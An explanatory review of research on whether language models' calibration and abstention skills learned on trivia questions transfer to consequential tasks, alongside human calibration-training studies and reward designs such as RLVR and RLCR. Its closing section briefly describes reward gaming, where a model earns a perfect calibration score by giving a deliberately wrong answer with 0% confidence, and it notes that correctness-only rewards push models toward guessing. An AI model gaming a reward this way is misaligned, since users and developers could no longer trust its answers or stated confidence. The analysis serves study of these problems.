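# Whether calibration and abstention learned on short questions transfer to consequential tasks

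## What calibration and abstention are, and what it means for them to transfer

Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same idea applies to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write a probability beside its answer. That probability is the model's *stated confidence*. A model can also *abstain*, which means declining to answer or act, asking for help, or handing the task to someone else. Both abilities matter because a language model writes false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers get little warning from the prose itself.

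Developers can train models in both calibration and abstention, mostly using short factual questions with one checkable answer, such as those in TriviaQA, a widely used collection of quiz questions. These are convenient because a program can mark the answers against a key. But people would most like a warning on other kinds of tasks, where a model may reason for pages before it answers, write a report of fifty separate claims, operate software for hours, estimate the odds of an election or advise a patient. Whether quiz training helps on these tasks is a question of *transfer*, which means that training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the training did not include.

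### Calibration and discrimination

The strict definition of calibration goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. Kalai and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *t*, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast is *t*. A much weaker test compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days.

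A model can meet even the strict version and still state confidence that is useless for finding its wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 60% of trivia questions right and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same number. This model lacks *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

Researchers use three measures to distinguish these properties. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sort answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten or fifteen of them, and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The constant model's answers all fall into one group with no gap, so its ECE is 0. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures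 discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties given half credit (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). The constant model ties every time and gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while a perfect ranking gets 1. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The constant model's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, which is why some training methods use the score as a reward.

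If the constant model still estimates 60% on harder tasks, of which it completes 20%, it is overconfident by 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate makes its calibration perfect again but leaves its AUROC at 0.5.

A sorting model might also get 60 of 100 trivia questions right. It states 90% confidence on fifty of them and gets 45 right, and it states 30% on the other fifty and gets 15 right. On 100 hard tasks, it states 90% for twenty and completes twelve, and it states 30% for eighty and completes eight. Its stated confidence is now far too high, but it still distinguishes likelier successes from less likely ones, since the model completes 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could correct the numbers by replacing 90% with 60% and 30% with 10%. Fitting such a correction to past results is called *recalibration*.

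| Model and tasks | States | Right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, trivia | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Constant, hard tasks | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Constant, hard tasks, recalibrated | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sorting, trivia | 90% or 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Sorting, hard tasks | 90% or 30% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Sorting, hard tasks, recalibrated | 60% or 10% | 20% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

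The Brier column reflects calibration, discrimination and the *base rate*, which is the share of tasks of a given kind that the model gets right. On the hard tasks, the recalibrated constant model scores slightly better (0.16) than the uncorrected sorting model (0.17), even though its confidence carries no information about individual tasks. The constant model also scores better on hard tasks (0.16) than on trivia (0.24), although it has perfect calibration and no discrimination on both. The base rate explains this second difference, because outcomes that nearly always go one way are easier to forecast. Statisticians therefore split the Brier score into reliability (calibration error) minus resolution (how far the groups' success rates differ from the average) plus uncertainty (the base rate times one minus the base rate).

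*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applied this split to 842 questions put to small open models of the Qwen2.5 family, which got 28% of them right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question, an alternative measure of confidence, had a worse ECE of 0.070 but twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The ECE of stated confidence was low because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, it never went above 50% once calibrated. A low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

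AUROC can also mislead when it pools different kinds of task. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on every trivia question and 20% on every hard task, and is right at those rates. Within each kind, AUROC is 0.5, but pooling 100 of each gives 0.71, because the model's confidence is lower on the kind of task it fails more often. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools. Before training, confidence ranked tasks by difficulty with an AUROC of 0.825, but separated good from bad attempts at the same task with only 0.606. Training raised the between-task figure to 0.848–0.897, though only one variant's gain was statistically significant. The within-task figure ended between 0.585 and 0.661, and no variant met the criterion the researchers had set for it in advance.

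AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task itself, a problem psychologists have long dealt with. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes measures from signal detection theory that correct for this. Those measures usually need constrained answer formats, which makes them harder to use for comparing quiz questions with open-ended work.

### A lower number or a better signal

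A *level shift* is a uniform rise or fall in stated confidence. Language models tend to start out overconfident, so training them only to state lower confidence can reduce ECE even on tasks they weren't trained on. This is somewhat useful, but much less so than teaching them to recognize their own errors. A single shift also cannot suit every base rate. If the constant model's confidence were lowered to 20% to match its accuracy on hard tasks, it would be underconfident by 40 points on trivia.

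For example, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with target confidences attached. On mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On eight benchmarks of other kinds, including TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Outside mathematics, the model had become less overconfident but slightly worse at ranking its answers. A reader who looked only at ECE would miss the second change and conclude that the skill had transferred.

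Ranking can also improve on unfamiliar material while the level of confidence becomes less accurate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. In one ablation, they removed the step that converts the model's agreement with itself into the past success rate of answers with that much agreement. Including the step lowered ECE by 0.27 and left AUROC unchanged within the margin of error, so it mainly affected the level of confidence.

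Calibration and discrimination can also change separately in people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants who saw an AI's poorly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated, with little or no relative gain in discrimination.

Rescaling a model's confidence can close a calibration gap, but it cannot restore a lost ranking. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about classifiers facing unfamiliar subtypes of their data. A model that keeps its ranking on a new task but has the wrong overall level of confidence needs a few hundred marked outcomes, perhaps fewer, to correct that level, whereas one that has lost its ranking needs a new source of information.

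### Signal, report and decision rule

A model's stated "70%" or "I don't know" involves three things that training can change separately. The *signal* is whatever information inside the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The *report* is the confidence the model expresses. The *decision rule* is the threshold for answering rather than abstaining.

Research on humans and animals separates forming a sense of confidence from acting on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two stages in language models. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would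 abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or wording. It was equally likely to abstain or answer when that confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, they altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The abstention rate went from 66.5% to 7.0%. They estimate that about 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed rule for acting on it. They also found that the option probabilities and the model's verbal rating were both "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation", so the internal signal can be more informative than either measure.

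How closely a model's reported confidence tracks the underlying signal depends partly on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues elicited confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels running from certain to no idea, and as a choice between answering and passing. If all three expressed one stable quantity, they should have ranked the questions alike, but the correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result suggests that a single prompt is not a reliable measure of what a model has learned.

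### When to abstain

A decision rule needs a threshold, and the threshold comes from the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *c* = 9, the threshold is 90%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average in the first case and loses 3 in the second, though its chance of being right is the same. Higher stakes are a reason to require a higher probability before answering. A model that responds to them by stating a lower probability is confusing its probability estimate with its rule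 for when to answer.

Other scoring schemes give the same result. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scale on which answering is worth *p* minus the threshold. If abstaining also loses points, the threshold changes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the general formula for it: the score for abstaining minus the score for a wrong answer, divided by the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine, the threshold drops from 90% to 85% when handing the task to a human expert loses half a point instead of none.

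Discrimination also raises scores of this kind. With *c* = 1, the constant model answers all 100 trivia questions and scores 60 − 40 = 20. The sorting model answers only the fifty it marked 90% and scores 45 − 5 = 40. On the hard tasks, the constant model still states 60%, so it attempts everything and scores 20 − 80 = −60. A level shift to 20% makes it decline every task and raises its score to zero, the best it can do without a way to pick out the promising tasks. The sorting model attempts its twenty most promising tasks and scores 4.

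Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as students do when they know how an exam will be marked. The idea appeared earlier in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They tested it on four frontier models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question.

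Such a score cannot show whether the probability or the rule was at fault. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With the wording unchanged, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. A model can evidently become much more cautious without adjusting its caution to the stakes.

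Ghosh and colleagues' data show a similar mismatch. Their answer-or-pass format gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that states 90% confidence or more should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of such cases.

Moon also tested applying the threshold externally, to recalibrated estimates of correctness, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 4% at 0.9, so the models did contain a usable signal. But the recalibration used marked answers to the test questions themselves. When the same procedure was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, another collection of short factual questions, it answered too many questions at a threshold of 0.75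 and scored worse than always abstaining. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious. A method for converting a model's signal into a probability can therefore fail to transfer even between two sets of one-line questions.

### Doubt that information removes, and doubt that it does not

*Epistemic* uncertainty can be removed by more information. *Aleatoric* uncertainty concerns outcomes that nobody can know in advance, such as the next toss of a fair coin. Uncertainty about trivia is almost purely epistemic. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example of arbitrary facts. No pattern explains a person's birthday, so a model cannot work it out if the date was not in its training data, but anyone with the right document can look it up.

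Calibration scores don't distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge from uncertainty that comes from chance. A 50% on a half-remembered capital city counts the same as a 50% on a coin toss, even though it makes sense to look up the capital and to give 50% as the final answer for the coin. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 90% would be prudent about capitals, but it would also never forecast a close election. Training on questions with known answers gives a model no practice at telling these cases apart.

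The boundary also depends on when the forecast is made. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that it matches the key is 0 or 1, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. Before the model starts, there is also chance in its own behaviour, since many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Predicting whether the model will solve a question is therefore different from predicting whether its written answer is correct, and the second forecast can draw on the attempt.

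### Two kinds of evidence

To show transfer, researchers have to train a model on one kind of task, test it on another, and compare it with the same model before that training or after a different one. Steyvers and colleagues did this with three training sets and three unseen benchmarks, on misconceptions, medicine and law. They also checked that accuracy had stayed about the same, because a model that gets better at a subject can look better calibrated even if its self-assessment hasn't changed. Damani and colleagues made a tighter comparison by training two copies of one model on the same multi-step questions, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for calibrated confidence as well. If the two copies then differ on unseen datasets, the added reward is the likely cause.

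Many more studies take a finished model and compare its confidence across formats. Ghosh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal states to predict, before any answer appeared, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. The classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on factual recall and 0.79 on mathematical reasoning. But the two sets of questions differ in subject, length and difficulty. For nine of the eleven recall cases, a classifier that counted words in the question did as well as one reading the model's early layers, so part of what looks like self-knowledge may be a property of the questions. Comparisons like this can show where a model's confidence is poor, but without a copy of the model that had no quiz training, they cannot show whether that training made its confidence there better, worse or no different.

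Controlled experiments are also limited by how far their test tasks are from their training tasks. Researchers call a test *out-of-domain* when it differs in kind from the training tasks, but the label covers both a move from mathematics to trivia, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, and a larger move from trivia to a week of unsupervised programming. Multiple-choice questions about medicine are closer to a quiz than to a medical consultation.

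## What training on general-knowledge questions did for people

Psychologists trained people in calibration, and tested whether the skill carried over to other tasks, decades before anyone tried this with language models. They also relied mostly on general-knowledge questions. Their experiments use two formats. In the first, a person answers a two-option question, such as whether a statement is true or false, and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. In the second, the person gives a low and a high figure for a quantity they don't know, such as the height of the Hoover Dam, aiming for a range with, say, an 80% chance of containing the true figure. If only half of someone's 80% ranges contain the true figure, the ranges are too narrow and the person is overconfident.

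People who improve on range questions may only be widening every range so that more of them contain the true value, without getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

### Quick learning and limited transfer

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. Training also helped modestly on several related probability tasks, but not at all on two others.

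People improved quickly, which suggests they learned that their confidence estimates were generally too high. One round of feedback is enough to discover that. Learning to recognize their own wrong answers would presumably take longer and keep improving with practice.

People can also improve quickly and still be far too confident. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts*, a review written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, cites an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which Harvard MBA students gave ranges that were meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value. The ranges should have missed it 2% of the time, but they missed it 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterwards.

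*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) describes two other experiments on transfer, which had mixed results. In 1961, Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks and found that they also improved on a separate task, though by less. In 1999, Bornstein and Zickafoose tested whether training on general-knowledge questions carried over to eyewitness memory. The training made people less overconfident about what they had seen, but improved neither calibration nor resolution (how far success rates differ between confidence levels). Overconfidence can fall without calibration improving if average confidence comes down toward average accuracy but individual confidence levels still don't match their success rates.

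### From the Nile to sandstone

Babadimas and colleagues then tested whether training on general-knowledge questions carries over to a professional subject. They recruited 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering at the University of Adelaide. Everyone gave 80% ranges for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, and the researchers split the participants into two groups with similar scores. One group, eventually 25 people, received a document with a plot of their ranges against the true answers, an explanation of overconfidence and encouragement to give wider ranges. The other 29 received no feedback. Both groups then answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

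In the trained group, the share of ranges containing the truth rose from 42% to 59% on general-knowledge questions, still far short of 80%. On petroleum questions, the share was 50%. That is a statistically significant 8 points above the group's starting 42%, about half the 17-point gain on general knowledge. But about half of the controls' ranges on petroleum questions also contained the truth, so the trained group did no better than the controls.

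The two comparisons disagree because the trained group started at 42%, below the controls' first score. This gap was not statistically significant, but it was large enough to matter when interpreting an 8-point effect. If it reflected a real difference between the groups, the trained group caught up on petroleum questions and the feedback probably helped. If the trained group was unlucky on the first test, its score would have risen without any training. Twenty-five people are too few to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback document into the control group, which made the groups less comparable. They conclude only that any transfer was well short of complete.

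The benefits of such training may also fade. Of the 54 participants, 31 had already taken a course that taught calibration, but they were no better calibrated than the others.

Babadimas and colleagues suggest that *recognition failure* caused the shortfall. People who have learned to solve one problem often fail to apply the solution to another with the same structure because the two look different. A petroleum student may treat a question about sandstone as a matter of professional knowledge and not notice that it calls for the same caution as a question about the Nile. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had similarly attributed the limited transfer they found to people's failure to relate the new tasks to the trained one.

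If this is right, training on several kinds of problem should transfer further, because it helps people see the general principle. Adams and Adams trained people on several tasks and got moderate transfer. A hint telling participants to use what they had just learned should also recover much of the lost benefit. Babadimas and colleagues propose this experiment but did not run it. They also suggest that people use different mental processes to reach expert knowledge and general knowledge, in which case a hint might help less.

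### Better self-knowledge or lower confidence

A small experiment on software estimates is consistent with recognition failure, but also shows how little may transfer. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) asked 14 people for 90% ranges in three rounds of questions about software projects, such as how many person-years of work had gone into the office suite LibreOffice. Seven had attended a trivia-based calibration session the day before. Their ranges contained the true value more often than the other seven's in every round, although only the second round's difference was statistically significant. One trained participant wrote afterwards that they had gone back to their "bad habits" on the first software test and then widened their ranges for the other two.

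The trivia group's ranges contained the true value more often because they were wider. Their midpoints, which Goldenson and Stoddard treated as best guesses, were not significantly closer to the truth than those of the other seven. That is unsurprising, since trivia doesn't teach facts about software, and wider ranges are the right correction for overconfident people. But the result does not show that the trivia group got better at telling which of their estimates were unreliable.

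Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, ran a sharper test because they used both question formats with the same people. They studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour online course sold by Hubbard Decision Research, consultant Douglas Hubbard's firm. The course includes six general-knowledge tests with feedback and teaches two main techniques. In the *equivalent bet*, trainees imagine choosing between $1,000 if their answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with the probability they stated. They lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In the *premortem*, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

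Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 90% ranges for 20 others, all about the populations of large cities. Kelly and Mandel chose question sets that an earlier group had found similarly difficult or familiar. On the range questions, the analysts were overconfident at first and improved greatly. On the true/false questions, they were underconfident at first and became more so. Averaged over both formats, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1 point. The final average was close to zero because their underconfidence on the true/false questions offset their remaining overconfidence on the range questions. The course would have looked highly effective if tested only with range questions and harmful if tested only with true/false questions.

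Analysts who improved more on one format did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident without making them better at monitoring their own knowledge. The course materials may have contributed to this, since they contain far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and in a premortem people look only for reasons to doubt an answer.

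The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Kelly and Mandel compared each analyst's average confidence with their overall accuracy and did not measure discrimination, so some analysts may have become better at ranking their answers while also becoming too cautious. Changes measured on 20 questions are noisy, which would weaken any correlation between the formats. The study also had no control group. Earlier work had found Canadian intelligence forecasts to be underconfident, so other professions might respond differently. Still, it is hard to say that a course teaches calibration if it makes underconfident people more underconfident.

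The analysts applied the lesson to both formats, including the one where it was wrong, so a failure to recognize that the training applied does not explain this result. A reminder to use the training would help people who had learned a general skill but failed to apply it. If they had only learned to be less sure, it would make underconfident people worse calibrated.

Feedback does not always improve calibration, even on the kind of questions used in training. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, tested two training regimes and found that neither improved calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

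### Forecasts of real events

The strongest evidence that brief training can improve people's judgments about real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training.

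| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training roughly halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. Average confidence fell by 1.4 points and the share of correct forecasts rose by 0.8 points, so lower confidence accounts for more of the change than better forecasting. The reduction in teams was similar in size but not statistically significant. Even the untrained forecasters were well calibrated by the standards of laboratory studies, where overconfidence averages about 9 points. All the forecasters received regular feedback on their Brier scores, which may have helped preserve the benefits of training.

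Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, examined four years of the same project and found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. They also report that training improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than shift forecasts up or down overall.

The course included a knowledge test on which people stated their confidence and then learned how they had done, but it also taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models and watch for common biases. It warned against excessive caution as well as overconfidence. Moore and colleagues say they cannot tell which parts worked.

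In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues let trained forecasters mark which of the taught principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when forecasters reported comparing the event with similar past ones. This is only a correlation, and people may make such comparisons mostly on questions with good precedents. In the first year, trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. Practice on quiz questions would not obviously teach either habit.

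*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) comes closer to testing simple practice. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour, and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers call the training "generic" and say that it can generalize across domains, which suggests that its questions came from outside football, though they may not have been trivia. The analysis also relied on statistically matching similar participants, and the researchers regard the result as only a proof of concept.

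Hubbard makes a much stronger claim. In a 2016 book with Richard Seiersen, quoted in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts*, he reports that 80% of trainees are ideally calibrated by the end of a half-day workshop. The book's answer to whether this carries over to real-life uncertainties is "an unequivocal yes". Its main evidence is a 1997 test in which Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a technology research firm, and then gave them 20 predictions about the industry, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip by June 1. The analysts' confidence closely matched their results, while 16 untrained executives from client companies were very overconfident on the same predictions.

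The training was not randomly assigned, as the Open Philanthropy review points out, and the review's author had not seen the details of the study. The two groups also had different jobs. Giga's analysts studied the industry for a living, so they may have been better calibrated than their clients before Hubbard trained them.

Twenty predictions about one industry over five months are also a small sample, because one delay or price change can affect several of them at once. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who do not learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Lichtenstein had run the classic training experiment, and she and Kadane concluded that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

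Hubbard's claim has little published support. In *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader describes asking Hubbard for studies of whether trivia practice improves other forecasts. Hubbard suggested his own book, a Wikipedia page and *Superforecasting*, which is about the Good Judgment Project. That project's training covered much more than trivia. Kelly and Mandel's independent test of Hubbard's course provides evidence that the course improves range estimates, but not that it improves calibration in general.

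Training people on the task itself avoids the problem of transfer. Geologists at Shell had assigned a 40% chance of oil to sites that yielded it less than 20% of the time, according to an account quoted in the Open Philanthropy review. Shell gave them files on past wells with the results removed, asked for probabilities and then revealed what had happened. Afterwards, about 30% of the wells they gave a 30% chance produced oil. The account mentions no comparison group, but the geologists were at least practising the judgment the company needed.

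## How language models are taught to state confidence and to abstain

Language models can get far more feedback than Shell's geologists did. Developers can ask a model tens of thousands of questions, mark every answer automatically and adjust the model after each batch. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. What a model learns about its own uncertainty depends on how the reward accounts for confidence and abstention, and the most common reward doesn't account for either.

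### Why rewarding correctness encourages guessing

Developers usually use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) to train models to reason. A checker gives 1 point if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, so "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so the model does better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so claiming to be certain doesn't lower the model's score.

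Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, create the same incentive. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, surveys popular benchmarks and finds that most give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini is slightly more accurate, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they can end up training models to guess without intending to.

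Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and scored the models by it, the double-checking versions scored higher than the ordinary ones at every penalty for errors, including zero. With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

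Some false answers originate in *pretraining*, when a model first learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but a reward for correctness does not encourage abstention.

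This argument explains why models guess, but better scoring rules alone would not stop them from guessing badly, as those four models showed when they scored below zero at high penalties. A model also needs a roughly accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include stated confidence. Their method is called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

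correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one loses *q*².

Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, it gains 1 point when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 0.6, it gains 0.84 when right and loses 0.36 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Understating confidence also lowers the expected reward, which is 0.27 if the model states 0.3. Under RLVR, the expected reward would be 0.6 in all three cases.

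For an answer with chance *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. That leaves *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model is also rewarded for giving the best answer it can.

RLCR is closely related to the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an exam draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is above *t*. A right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t*, and abstaining scores 0. RLCR's reward is exactly twice the average score over all thresholds. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this connection. In effect, RLCR trains a model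 for all thresholds at once, and the user can later choose one that suits the stakes.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for short answers that combine facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, and removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. On held-out questions of the same kind, they found:

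| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the RLVR model, and its accuracy was about one point lower. The RLVR model's results are consistent with always stating about 100% confidence. Its ECE is lower than the untrained model's mainly because its accuracy rose.

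RLCR also improved discrimination, so it did more than lower the model's stated confidence on every answer. But the RLVR model's token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better (0.72) than the RLCR model's stated confidence did (0.69). This suggests that much of the information needed to tell them apart was already present after ordinary training, and that RLCR mostly taught the model to report it.

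The new reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without one.

Removing paragraphs may also have made confidence easier to learn. In a similar test by Tan and colleagues, a smaller model trained for correctness got 63% of questions right with both relevant paragraphs present, 43% with one missing and 21% with both missing. A model can learn much about whether it will be right by checking whether the evidence is there, a cue that many tasks lack. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for RLVR. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but the remaining error was much larger than on HotpotQA.

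### How models can game calibration rewards

A model rewarded only for calibration can get the best possible Brier score, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.24. RLCR avoids this problem by adding a bonus for correctness that is large enough to give the second answer a higher expected reward.

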